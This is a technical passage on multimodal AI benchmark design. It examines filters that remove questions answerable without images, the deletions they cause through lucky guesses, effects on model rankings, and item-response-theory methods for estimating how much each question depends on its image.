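A similar rule removed less from a larger pool. Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, started with 386,324 questions from 43 benchmarks. Where they had enough text-only scores, they deleted questions on which models without images had an average score of at least two-thirds. They also deleted questions that every model answered correctly with the image. Together, the two filters removed 30.0% of the questions.

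### B-Clean's single correct answer

B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose in *Mirage*, is much stricter. It tests each model in the comparison with silent removal, then deletes every question that *any* of them answers correctly. An optional step then trains a text-only model on the deleted questions, and on the benchmark's training set if there is one, and removes any remaining questions that model can answer. The results below don't include this step.

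| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

(The scores are all with images, before and after filtering.)

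GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected by chance. A model that merely lacked visual skill should score about 20%, so the fall doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 could barely read the microscope images.

The way B-Clean selects questions probably explains part of the fall. Suppose a model can't interpret an image and gives the answer it would have given without it. B-Clean has already deleted every question for which that answer was right, so the model scores zero on the remaining questions, where random guessing would score 20%. The low score therefore exaggerates how much of GPT-5.1's original accuracy came from shortcuts.

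For the same reason, each of the three models has a text-only score of zero on the cleaned questions. Subtracting this from the score with images would give a large image gain that means very little. To measure the gain on a filtered benchmark, testers should run the models without images again or, better, use a model that took no part in the filtering. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with those of other models.

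### How many questions go by luck

A model that guesses will sometimes be right, and a strict filter then deletes a question that had nothing wrong with it. *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned collection of 33 datasets from the company DatologyAI, gives the formula for this. If $M$ models each guess at random among $N$ options, the probability that at least one is right is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M}.$$

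If three models guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.75^3$, or 58%. With five options, it is $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a benchmark that had no shortcuts. It deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro, which had four options in this test, and 74% and 77% of the two benchmarks with five. These calculations assume that the models guess independently, which real models do not.

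The same assumption lets us roughly estimate how many deletions were due to luck. Suppose that some questions have a shortcut that at least one model can use, and that all three models guess at random on the rest. To match the number of questions that survived, the share with shortcuts would have to be about 41% on MMMU-Pro, 50% on MedXpertQA-MM and 55% on MicroVQA. B-Clean would then have deleted a further 34%, 24% and 22% of the questions because of lucky guesses. So shortcuts are common, but B-Clean also removes a lot of good questions.

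Real questions don't divide this neatly. On MicroVQA, the three models answered 44%, 45% and 32% of the questions correctly without images. B-Clean deleted 77% of the benchmark, close to the 79% it would have deleted if the models' successes had been unrelated. If most of the correct answers had come from a fixed group of leaky questions, the models' successes would have overlapped far more. It seems more likely that the text of many MicroVQA questions makes them a little easier to guess. The successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where the same calculation predicts deletions of 82% and 85% but B-Clean deleted 74% and 75%.

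Asking each model the same question several times helps separate luck from a reliable shortcut. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 open questions about images and videos, with the images and videos removed. The model scored 6.6%, or about 34 questions per attempt, but it answered only four questions correctly in all three attempts. Most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers. A filter based on one attempt would have removed about 34 questions, nearly all of them unnecessarily.

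Repeating a question doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because a model may give the same guess every time. Suppose a question asks how many of the three wheat treatments gave more than 4 tonnes per hectare, and the correct answer is 2. A model that defaults to 2 will be right eight times out of eight without having learned anything from the text. Using several models helps, as long as they don't all default to the same answer.

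The table compares how often three filters would delete a four-option question that no model can do better than guess at.

| Filter | Deletes a question if | Deleted by luck |
|---|---|---|
| B-Clean | Any of three models is right | 58% |
| MMStar | At least three of eight models are right | 32% |
| MMGist | Over half of 40 answers from five models are right | 0.02% to 10% |

The lower figure for MMGist applies if each of the 40 answers is an independent guess. The higher one applies if each model guesses once and repeats that answer, which leaves only five independent guesses. The true figure is presumably between the two.

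The right threshold also depends on the answer format. *DatBench* used 27 models with up to 10 billion parameters, so lucky guesses would have eliminated nearly all four-option questions if one correct answer had been enough to delete a question. It therefore applied that rule only to open questions, such as those in CharXiv about scientific charts, and set higher thresholds for multiple-choice and counting questions.

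With 27 models, at least one may guess the answer even to an open question. If each model has a 1% chance of guessing correctly, the chance that at least one does is 24%. If each has a 5% chance, which is plausible when the answer is a small whole number or a common colour, that rises to 75%. Many questions about charts have answers like these, so a designer should estimate how guessable each type of answer is before choosing the threshold.

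### Do rankings change?

The effects of filtering on model rankings look contradictory. MMGist's three filters barely changed the order of its 27 models (a Spearman correlation of 0.98), but B-Clean changed the order on two of its three benchmarks.

Part of the contrast comes from the number of models. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of 27 keeps the correlation with the old ranking above 0.999, while the same swap in a ranking of three lowers it to 0.5. MMGist's models were also far apart, with raw scores from 39.7% to 77.3%.

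*DatBench* calls rank correlation a "low-bar" metric because even random subsets of its questions ranked the models almost correctly. Models with 1 billion parameters were easy to tell from models with 8 billion. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts were harmless or that the filter kept the right questions.

Closely matched models changed places on MMGist. GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth, but less than half a point had separated it from the next three models. The filter did not consistently penalise the five inspectors, the models that ran it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18th to 22nd and GPT-5 Mini fell two places, but the other three inspectors held their positions or rose.

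Both of B-Clean's ranking changes involve GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the one on MedXpertQA-MM is less informative. Gemini led by only 0.4 points there before the filtering, and randomly deleting the same number of questions would have reversed the two models' order about four times in ten.

GPT-5.1 had led Gemini by eight points on MMMU-Pro. Deleting questions at random would reverse a lead that large less than 1% of the time, so the choice of which questions to delete must have mattered. Gemini's new lead of 1.1 points is five questions out of 428, effectively a tie.

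Asadi and colleagues' own counts for MMMU-Pro don't support their reading of the changes as a sign that shortcuts had partly inflated the original rankings. On the 1,302 questions that B-Clean deleted, GPT-5.1 scored 64% without images and 79% with them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% and 68%. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than Gemini from the text alone, so its lead on the deleted questions came from using the images better.

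Other differences between the studies could also matter. MMGist averages results from 18 benchmarks and keeps thousands of questions, so it has much less random error than a cleaned benchmark of a few hundred. Its ranking also reflects the removal of easy and faulty questions, in addition to those that models could answer from the text. Neither study reports what happens when the same number of questions is removed at random. Brown and colleagues used that control for their iterative pruning.

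Scores changed far more than rankings. The average score on MMGist fell by 20.3 points, or a third. Yuan and colleagues also report that the benchmark distinguishes models 78% better, but their measure divides the spread of scores by the average, so it rises when the average falls. The spread itself grew by only about a fifth.

### Sound questions and faulty ones

Some questions need their images but are still easier to guess because a model can rule out options without looking. Suppose a question asks for the wheat yield with mineral fertiliser and offers 0.04, 3.0, 4.2 or 4.5 tonnes per hectare. A model can rule out 0.04 without the chart, but it needs the chart to choose among the others, which are the heights of the three bars. If three models each guess among those three options, B-Clean will delete the question 70% of the time. If they can rule out two options, it will delete the question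 88% of the time.

Replacing 0.04 with a more plausible number would be better than discarding the question. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of human-like visual perception, removes or rewrites questions that can be answered from the text. A rewritten question has to go through the filter again, since the new options may contain new clues.

*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento et al., 2026) compared two filters on questions about videos of traffic accidents. The first, a version of MMStar's filter, deleted a question if at least two of four language models answered it. The second was B-Clean with two vision-language models. The paper then tested LLaVA-OneVision, which neither filter had used, on both sets of remaining questions.

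| Dataset and filter | Questions left | LLaVA-OneVision without video | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU, unfiltered | 2,453 | 45.7% | 20% |
| MM-AU, MMStar's method | 1,252 | 31.5% | 20% |
| MM-AU, B-Clean | 701 | 15.0% | 20% |
| VRU-Accident, unfiltered | 6,000 | 50.1% | 25% |
| VRU-Accident, MMStar's method | 3,926 | 37.2% | 25% |
| VRU-Accident, B-Clean | 2,709 | 21.8% | 25% |

MMStar's method left many shortcuts that the new model could use. B-Clean removed too much, pushing the new model's score below chance on both datasets. If the deletions had been due to independent lucky guesses, the new model would still have scored at about chance. Different models probably make similar guesses, so the filter would have mostly deleted questions for which the obvious guess was right. The obvious guess is now usually wrong, so a model could raise its score by avoiding it.

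Korkut and colleagues argue that yes-or-no filters like these discard useful questions along with the bad ones. They report that, on the questions B-Clean kept, video lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 20 points on MM-AU and 11 on VRU-Accident. But their other numbers imply that video raised accuracy by about 9 and 31 points, respectively, so this result doesn't support their case. The simpler argument about partly guessable questions still holds.

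Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If a question has a wrong answer key or is too vague to answer, models without the image will rarely match the key, so the question passes the filter. In MMGist, faulty questions made up 18% of those that reached the last filter. *DatBench* used GPT-5.2 to look for faults among the questions that all 27 of its models had failed, and removed 17.2% of ChartQA Pro, a set of difficult chart questions, and 24.3% of MMMU-Pro. A designer who uses a text-only filter should therefore check the answer keys after running it, when there are fewer keys to check and a larger share of them are likely to be wrong.

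### Lost coverage and the choice of models

A filter deletes more questions from some subjects than from others. *DatBench* lost 72% of its general questions, which come from the benchmarks MMMU-Pro, VQA v2 and MMBench. Language models can answer many history and medicine questions from what they learned in training, so a filter will tend to delete many of those questions and few visual puzzles. An average over the remaining questions then gives the puzzles more weight than the designer intended. Setting a minimum number of questions for each subject, or reporting each subject separately, prevents this.

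Scores on smaller benchmarks also have larger random errors. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, a score near 20% has a random error of about 2.6 points, compared with 1.2 on the full set. B-Clean could cut a benchmark of 200 chart questions to 50, too few to compare two good models.

The choice of filtering model also affects the result, though perhaps less than expected. *TokenSwap* (2026) describes a benchmark that replaces words in a question with pictures. Its filter used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find questions that a model could answer from the full text but not with the key words removed. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5 Mini as the filtering model, the ranking of nine models did not change. As with MMGist, an unchanged ranking is an easy test to pass, and it doesn't show that the two filters kept the same questions.

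B-Clean is designed to delete questions that the compared models can answer from text alone, so the remaining benchmark depends on which models are compared. Adding a fourth model to a comparison of three means filtering again, which produces a smaller benchmark and new scores for the first three. B-Clean is therefore reasonable for comparing a few models once, but unsuitable for a public leaderboard.

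Readers can judge a filter only if its designers publish the details. *HumanSightBench* also screened out questions that models found too easy, but admits that it doesn't specify which models it used, what threshold it set or how many questions it removed, so readers can't tell whether the screening affected the rankings. Designers should publish those details, along with the prompt, the number of answers per model and a list of the deleted questions.

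### Filtered benchmarks get old

A filter removes only the questions that its models could answer at the time. When Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean with three newer models, it deleted three-quarters of the questions that MMMU-Pro's 2024 filter had left. By the rough estimate above, luck explains less than half of those deletions. The newer models have more knowledge, and their training data may also have included the questions.

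Yuan and colleagues expect the same to happen to MMGist and suggest periodically repeating the whole procedure with newer models. The designer should keep the full original pool for this, including questions that no current model can answer. Ok and colleagues kept such questions in their cleaned pool because later models may solve them.

Ok and colleagues also tested whether a fixed selection of benchmarks still works as new models appear. They chose five benchmarks whose combined ranking of the 132 oldest models on a public leaderboard matched the ranking from all 14. When newer models brought the total to 203, the two rankings still had a correlation of about 0.99. This supports ranking models with fewer benchmarks, but it applies to whole benchmarks, not single questions. All five could become easier to answer without images while the ranking stayed the same.

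### Private and renewed test sets

Asadi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks inevitably end up in training data, and they call for benchmarks that are private or regularly updated. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, at least until a tester sends them to a company's servers. But a text-only model can still answer a secret question if the answer follows from general knowledge, careless wording or a caption.

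Keeping questions secret also does not stop a model from learning patterns that they share with public ones, as the text-only model for chest X-rays probably did. To make a private set more secure, the designer would have to write its questions differently from the public ones, or publish none.

There is little evidence that keeping test data private makes benchmarks last longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. Nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated and expert-curated ones less likely, while private test data made little difference. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and the study excluded multimodal benchmarks. Saturation also differs from leakage, because models can saturate a private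 benchmark by becoming good at the task.

Renewing the questions is more promising for charts than for most images, since a program can redraw many charts with new values. The designer can take other figures from papers published after the tested models finished training. Each new version still has to go through the text-only filter, because a new question can be as easy to guess as an old one. Scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the previous one, but running a few older models on both shows how much of any change comes from the questions.

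## Estimating how much each question depends on its image

Questions depend on their images to different degrees, but a filter has to either keep or delete each one, often based on a few right or wrong answers. One model's answer is weak evidence of how much a question depends on its image. If a model picks the right wheat yield from four options without the chart, it may have used a shortcut or guessed. If it gets the yield wrong with the chart, the question may be faulty, or the model may be bad at reading axes.

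Adding models reduces the noise slowly. With 14 models, the share that answers a question correctly has a random error of up to 13 points, and the difference between two such shares has one of up to 19, so the image gain on a single question is very uncertain. A plain average also ignores which models were right. A lone correct answer is probably luck if it comes from the weakest model, but if it comes from the strongest, the question is probably hard.

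### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, takes this into account. It gives each model an ability $\theta$, and each question a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance rises with ability, as these two questions of difficulty 0 show:

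| Model's ability | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |

The second question separates weak models from strong ones much better. Low discrimination can be a sign that a question is vague or has a wrong answer key, because strong models do little better than weak ones on such questions.

A program estimates all these numbers together by adjusting them until the predicted probabilities fit a table of right and wrong answers as well as possible. It doesn't use the content of the questions. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities if they fail on questions with different discrimination.

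The formula has two weaknesses for chart benchmarks. It predicts that a very weak model will almost never be right, but guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. Some versions add a term for guessing. The theory also assumes that a model's results on different questions are independent once its ability is accounted for. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that some AI benchmarks strain this assumption. Five questions about one chart would probably strain it too, because a model that misreads the axis may get all five wrong.

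### Four versions of each question

Ordinary item response theory gives each question a single difficulty, which doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from the image or the text. To separate the two sources, researchers give each model four versions of the question: with neither the image nor the question text, with the image only, with the text only, and with both. All four versions include the answer options, so the first can reveal clues in the options themselves.

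*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) compared average scores on four similar versions of each of 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing the missing image or text with one from another question. Only four benchmarks needed both inputs, and none of these was about charts, documents or text in images. On ChartQA, the question text alone raised accuracy 11.7 points above the random baseline. The image alone also beat the baseline, as it did on several newer benchmarks whose designers had focused on removing text shortcuts. The text-only scores may be too low, since a wrong image can mislead a model more than a missing one.

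### M3IRT

*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) introduces M3IRT, a method that applies item response theory to the four versions. M3IRT divides ability into four components: a base component that is always active, a visual one that applies when the model has the image, a textual one that applies when it has the text, and a joint one that applies only when it has both.

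The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simpler variant, M2IRT. Let $v$ be 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if not, and let $t$ be the same for the text. Then

$$\theta(v,t)=\theta_{\text{base}}+v\,\theta_{\text{visual}}+t\,\theta_{\text{textual}}+vt\,\theta_{\text{joint}},$$

$$b(v,t)=b_{\text{base}}-v\,b_{\text{visual}}-t\,b_{\text{textual}}-vt\,b_{\text{joint}}.$$

Suppose a model's four abilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and a wheat question's four difficulties are 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. For simplicity, discrimination is fixed at 1, although in M2IRT it can also change with the input.

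| Input, besides the options | Ability | Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 2.0 | 13% |
| Image | 0.6 | 1.8 | 23% |
| Text | 0.6 | 1.7 | 25% |
| Both | 2.1 | 0.0 | 89% |

The joint value is high because this question needs both inputs. Uebayashi and colleagues call that value "cross-modal difficulty", which is confusing because a higher value makes the question easier for a model that has both inputs. M3IRT itself also gives each component its own discrimination, so skill with images can matter more on some questions than on others.

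They tested both methods, M2IRT and M3IRT, with 24 models on MMMU, MathVista (mathematics with pictures, including graphs and tables) and SEED-Bench. They added faulty questions to each benchmark by swapping in images or text from other questions, so that half the pool was faulty. Each method then selected a small subset meant to rank the models as the original benchmark did. With 10% of the MMMU pool, the rank correlation with the original benchmark was 0.96 for M2IRT, 0.89 for M3IRT and 0.77 for random selection. On MathVista, M3IRT was only slightly better than random selection (0.92 against 0.89), and M2IRT was worse, at 0.81.

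Both methods also picked far fewer faulty questions than random choice did. On MMMU, 4% of the questions M2IRT picked were faulty, compared with 9% for M3IRT and 31% for random choice. (Random choice from a half-faulty pool should give about 50%, so either the pool contained fewer faulty questions than stated or the count missed some.) But many of the faulty questions make no sense, which makes them easier to detect than sensible questions with a real shortcut. And a subset that reproduces the original ranking will also reproduce any distortion that shortcuts caused in that ranking.

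The questions that the methods rate as most dependent on both inputs don't all seem to need their images. One shows a graph of a flying duck's velocity and asks when the duck stopped moving forward, which clearly requires the graph. Another, which M2IRT picked out, shows a table of an 82-year-old patient's vital signs and asks which receptor her inhaled medicine should block. The text mentions decades of smoking, worsening breathlessness and a poor lung-function result, so a doctor could probably answer without the table.

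The estimated abilities look even less reliable. On SEED-Bench, four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all received the maximum allowed values for visual and textual ability and zero for joint ability. On MMMU, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had the highest total ability, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Uebayashi and colleagues use the MMMU estimates to argue that some leading models rely on text instead of combining it with the image, but these odd results make their argument hard to accept.

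### Four kinds of dependence

M3IRT infers everything from models' answers. SRCoD, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, introduced in October 2026, also estimates how much information about the correct answer the image and text contain. It divides this information into four parts:

- redundant information, $R$, which the image and the text each provide;
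- visual information, $U_V$, which only the image provides;
- textual information, $U_Q$, which only the text provides;
- joint or synergistic information, $S$, which appears only when the two are combined.

For an image $V$, question text $Q$ and answer $A$, the parts add up as follows:

$$I(V;A)=R+U_V,\qquad I(Q;A)=R+U_Q,$$

$$I(V,Q;A)=R+U_V+U_Q+S.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the third leaves $U_V+S$, which equals $I(A;V\mid Q)$, the information that the image adds once the question is known. This is the formal measure of visual dependence. A question can therefore depend on its image either because the image supplies the answer by itself ($U_V$) or because the image supplies it only in combination with the text ($S$).

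There are three equations and four unknowns, so a method also needs a definition of redundancy. SRCoD uses one from Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*. For each question, they estimate how surprising each input is, $h(V)$ and $h(Q)$, and how surprising it remains once the answer is known. They then take the smaller value at each stage:

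$$r=\min\big(h(V),h(Q)\big)-\min\big(h(V\mid A),h(Q\mid A)\big).$$

The method was checked on logic problems with known results. In one, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input helps by itself and all the information is joint. The method estimated this information at 0.691 nats, close to the true value of 0.693 nats (one bit). However, the method needs the correct answer for each example. When one example was deliberately mislabeled, its estimated total information fell from 4.6 to −13.8, so a designer should correct the answer key before using the method.

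### From answers to four scores

SRCoD's response model has the same four components as M3IRT. The probability that a model answers correctly is

$$P=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k}(a_k\theta_k-b_k)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from ordinary item response theory and the sum covers the components that are active for the given input. The information estimates help to set each question's $a_k$ and $b_k$, and the models' answers then adjust them. The fitting procedure also penalises results that stray far from the information estimate. The penalty is weaker when that estimate is vague, with the four kinds about equally likely.

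SRCoD then predicts how often a model of average ability would answer correctly with neither input ($p_0$), the image ($p_v$), the text ($p_t$) and both ($p_{vt}$). Suppose these rates are 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.75. The four dependence scores are:

| Kind of dependence | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | $\min(p_v,p_t)-p_0$ | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Visual | $p_v-\max(p_t,p_0)$ | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
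| Textual | $p_t-\max(p_v,p_0)$ | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Joint | $p_{vt}-\max(p_v,p_t)$ | 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 |

The textual score is the highest, so SRCoD labels the question textual. The image gain is only 0.05, which fits that label.

SRCoD also uses the softmax function to convert the scores into a profile that adds up to 100%. Here the profile is 25% redundant, 16% visual, 35% textual and 25% joint (rounded). These percentages are not shares of the answer or probabilities that a label is right. Even a question that models always answer correctly with both inputs, and never with only one or neither, would be only 48% joint.

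The label alone can be badly misleading when the answer options give the answer away. If a model is right 80% of the time from the options alone, from the image or from the text, and 85% of the time with both inputs, the first three scores are zero and the joint score is 0.05. SRCoD would then label the question joint, although having both inputs raises accuracy by only five percentage points. A designer should therefore compare $p_0$ with the chance level before looking at the label, and should treat the label as uninformative if the highest score is close to zero.

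### Checking the labels against people

Zhang and colleagues compared the labels with human answers to 1,000 questions from each of ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. Three annotators first tried each question with everything visible, and the researchers kept it only if at least two were right. For each remaining question, five annotators then answered from the image and options, and five others answered from the question and options. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of the five annotators who saw it were right.

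| Human label | Image sufficient? | Text sufficient? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | A map highlights Wyoming, and the question asks for Wyoming's capital |
| Visual | Yes | No | A chart shows two ancient populations, and the question asks what explains the trend |
| Textual | No | Yes | A picture shows an amino acid, and the question asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate |
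| Joint | No | No | A graph of a nerve signal has numbered points, and the question asks which is the resting potential |

The results below show how often each method's label matched the human one.

| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Information estimate only | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Raw accuracy gaps | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
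| M3IRT | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

SRCoD's average lead over M3IRT is 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.9, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Its average lead over raw accuracy gaps is much larger, but it is only 4.5 points on MMMU, where the raw gaps did better than M3IRT. SRCoD's classifications still differed from people's on nearly four questions in ten, which is too many for a designer to delete questions based on SRCoD alone. Agreement could be somewhat higher for a designer who only wants to know whether the image is needed, because confusing visual with joint dependence would no longer count as an error.

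Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Agreement among annotators was moderate, at 0.56 for the image version and 0.63 for the text version, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lucky guesses also affect the labels. If five people guess independently among four options, at least three will be right 10% of the time. With two options, that rises to 50%, so a question that needs both inputs would get the joint label only a quarter of the time. At least two of the ScienceQA questions that Zhang and colleagues give as examples have only two options.

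### When people are the wrong reference

Testing people provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses. If every model gets a chart question wrong but three people can read the answer off the chart, the question is probably sound. People's guesses without the image also show how well common sense alone can answer the questions. In *Visual7W* (2015), groups of five people answered four-option questions about photographs they couldn't see. Their majority choice was right 35.3% of the time, and 43.9% of the time on questions beginning with "why". Agrawal and colleagues used such guesses as wrong options in the multiple-choice version of their dataset, because they were plausible answers that didn't come from the image.

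People can badly underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text alone. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) asked people to answer open questions about photographs without seeing them, and they got 7.9% right. A network that had learned the common answers from the text of similar questions scored 17.2%.

Current models have also learned more facts than most annotators. Suppose a question names a drug and asks which of four curves in a figure shows its effect, and each answer option describes one curve. A model that has learned the drug's pharmacology can pick the right description without the figure. An annotator who has never heard of the drug can't, so the human label will be visual or joint. If SRCoD labels the question textual, the comparison counts that as a mistake, even though the label is correct for the models.

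Crowd workers are especially unsuitable for expert questions. Uebayashi and colleagues gave nine workers 200 questions from each of their three benchmarks. With both image and text, the workers averaged 41% on MMMU and 23% on MathVista, while the models averaged 52% on each. The workers did worse on MathVista with both inputs than with one, so their answers are weak evidence of what the questions require. M3IRT's joint values were almost uncorrelated with the workers' results on MMMU (about 0.08) and slightly negatively correlated with them on MathVista. On SEED-Bench, where the workers scored 62%, the correlation was 0.35.

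Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping only questions that most annotators could answer with everything visible. However, this filter removes the hardest questions, including those on which models' and annotators' knowledge differs most. Specialists would be a better reference for scientific figures, though even they may know less than a model about neighbouring fields.

### Weak readers and the choice of models

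A question's profile also depends on which models answered it. SRCoD used 14, ranging from Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as LLaVA 7B. With four inputs per model, each question has 56 right or wrong answers, from which the method must estimate four discriminations and four difficulties. Text-only work can use far more models. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192.

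The information estimates make SRCoD less sensitive to the number of models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it to random groups of four to 12 models, its agreement with people fell less than M3IRT's. They also left out all the Qwen or Ministral models, labelled the questions with the rest, and tested the labels on the omitted models. On questions labelled joint, these models scored 11 to 23 points higher with both inputs than with the better single one. The labels therefore carry over to new models on average, but any particular label could still be wrong.

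Families of models also differ in how they use images. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied the same four-part division to 26 models, measuring what influenced their answers, right or wrong. Some families consistently relied more on combining image and text, and others more on language. Xiu and colleagues describe their results as profiles of how models behave on the benchmarks, "not labels of the datasets themselves". Results for single questions should likewise be read as descriptions of model behavior rather than labels of the questions.

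For charts, the main danger is that every model in the group reads them badly. Here is an invented question about a crowded line chart, answered by two groups that differ only in how well they do with both inputs:

| Models | Neither | Image | Text | Both | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chart readers | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Joint (0.60) |
| Poor chart readers | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 | Textual (0.04) |

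Models that read charts poorly make a good chart question look answerable from the text. Zhang and colleagues warn that other gaps in models' skills may also distort the results. If models understand molecular diagrams poorly, questions may seem to need both the image and the text more than they do. If models struggle with tables of counts, the image may seem to contribute less than it does. A designer can guard against these errors by including several models that read charts well, and by leaving unlabeled any question that those models rarely answer correctly when they can see both the image and the text.

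The prompts may also distort the profiles by making questions seem less answerable from their text than they are. SRCoD's text-only prompt states that no image is available, much like the told-to-guess test, which produced lower scores than silent removal in the *Mirage* experiments. It also requires a single letter with no working, which could lower scores on questions that need calculation.

M3IRT and SRCoD have been tested only on multiple-choice questions, and extending them to open questions isn't straightforward. A model that sees the wheat chart and four options can often guess the question, but the chart alone doesn't show whether the answer should be a yield, a difference or the name of a treatment. For open questions, a designer can still estimate how much the image adds by comparing many models' results on the text-only and full versions.

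## Checking that a correct answer came from reading the figure

Even when a question is impossible to answer without its chart, a system can get it right without reading the chart properly. Software may convert the chart to text first, so the answering model never receives an image. Or the model may misread the chart and still pick the right option.

### Six evidence paths to the same model

*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, an anonymous submission to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, introduces the Vision-Stripping Test. The test keeps the question, the grader and the answering model the same, and changes only the evidence path. The answering model is Qwen3-8B, a small language model that can't see images. Besides the question, it receives one of the following:

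1. nothing;
2. plain text that software has read off the image;
3. a structured extraction, which adds layout, tables, formulas and simple measurements;
4. a general caption from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model that hasn't seen the question;
5. a caption from the same model after it has seen the question, with instructions not to answer it;
6. evidence that the same model gathers in up to three steps, using the extraction tools and its own view of the image.

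The results below are for ChartQA and MMMU. In the last row, the small vision model answers the question itself.

| Evidence | ChartQA | 95% interval | MMMU | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 0–5% | 46.2% | 42–51% |
| Plain text | 0.0% | 0–4% | 44.0% | 38–50% |
| Structured extraction | 15.0% | 9–23% | 50.2% | 46–55% |
| General caption | 21.0% | 14–30% | 55.4% | 51–60% |
| Question-guided caption | 29.0% | 21–39% | 51.1% | 44–58% |
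| Evidence gathered with tools | 33.0% | 25–43% | 63.0% | 53–72% |
| Image, answered directly | 40.0% | 31–50% | 48.3% | 44–53% |

The ChartQA questions clearly depend on their charts, which plain text can't replace. Text extraction from the wheat chart, for example, would return the treatment names and axis numbers but not the height of any bar. Still, a general caption was enough to answer 21% of the questions. In those cases, one model read the chart and another worked out the answer, so the score measures the two models together.

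The samples are too small to rank the better paths. The ChartQA intervals match a sample of 100 questions, although the paper lists 200. On MMMU, the intervals match 500 questions for the run without evidence but only 100 for the run with tools. The 17-point difference between those two runs could therefore be partly because one set of questions was easier.

The prompt also tells Qwen3-8B that it has no access to the image. This makes the first row closer to a test where the model is told to guess than to one where the image is removed without telling the model, so the 46.2% on MMMU may be too low.

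For each question, the paper also reports the first path in the list that solved it. On ChartQA, this was structured extraction for 15% of the questions, the general caption for 10% and the question-guided caption for 14%. Tools added only 1%, and no path solved the remaining 59%. The paper says this remainder isn't an artifact of weak tools. But GPT-5.4 answered more than 90% of the ChartQA questions in the *Chartographer* experiments, so a better model could probably read most of the 59%. The prompt printed in the paper also asks for an option letter, which would be a handicap on ChartQA's open questions if the researchers used it unchanged.

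This way of counting is less useful for multiple-choice questions, because each path gives the model another chance to guess. Six independent guesses among four options include at least one correct answer 82% of the time. On MMMU, structured extraction solved 14% of the questions for the first time, but failed on 10% that the model had answered correctly with no evidence.

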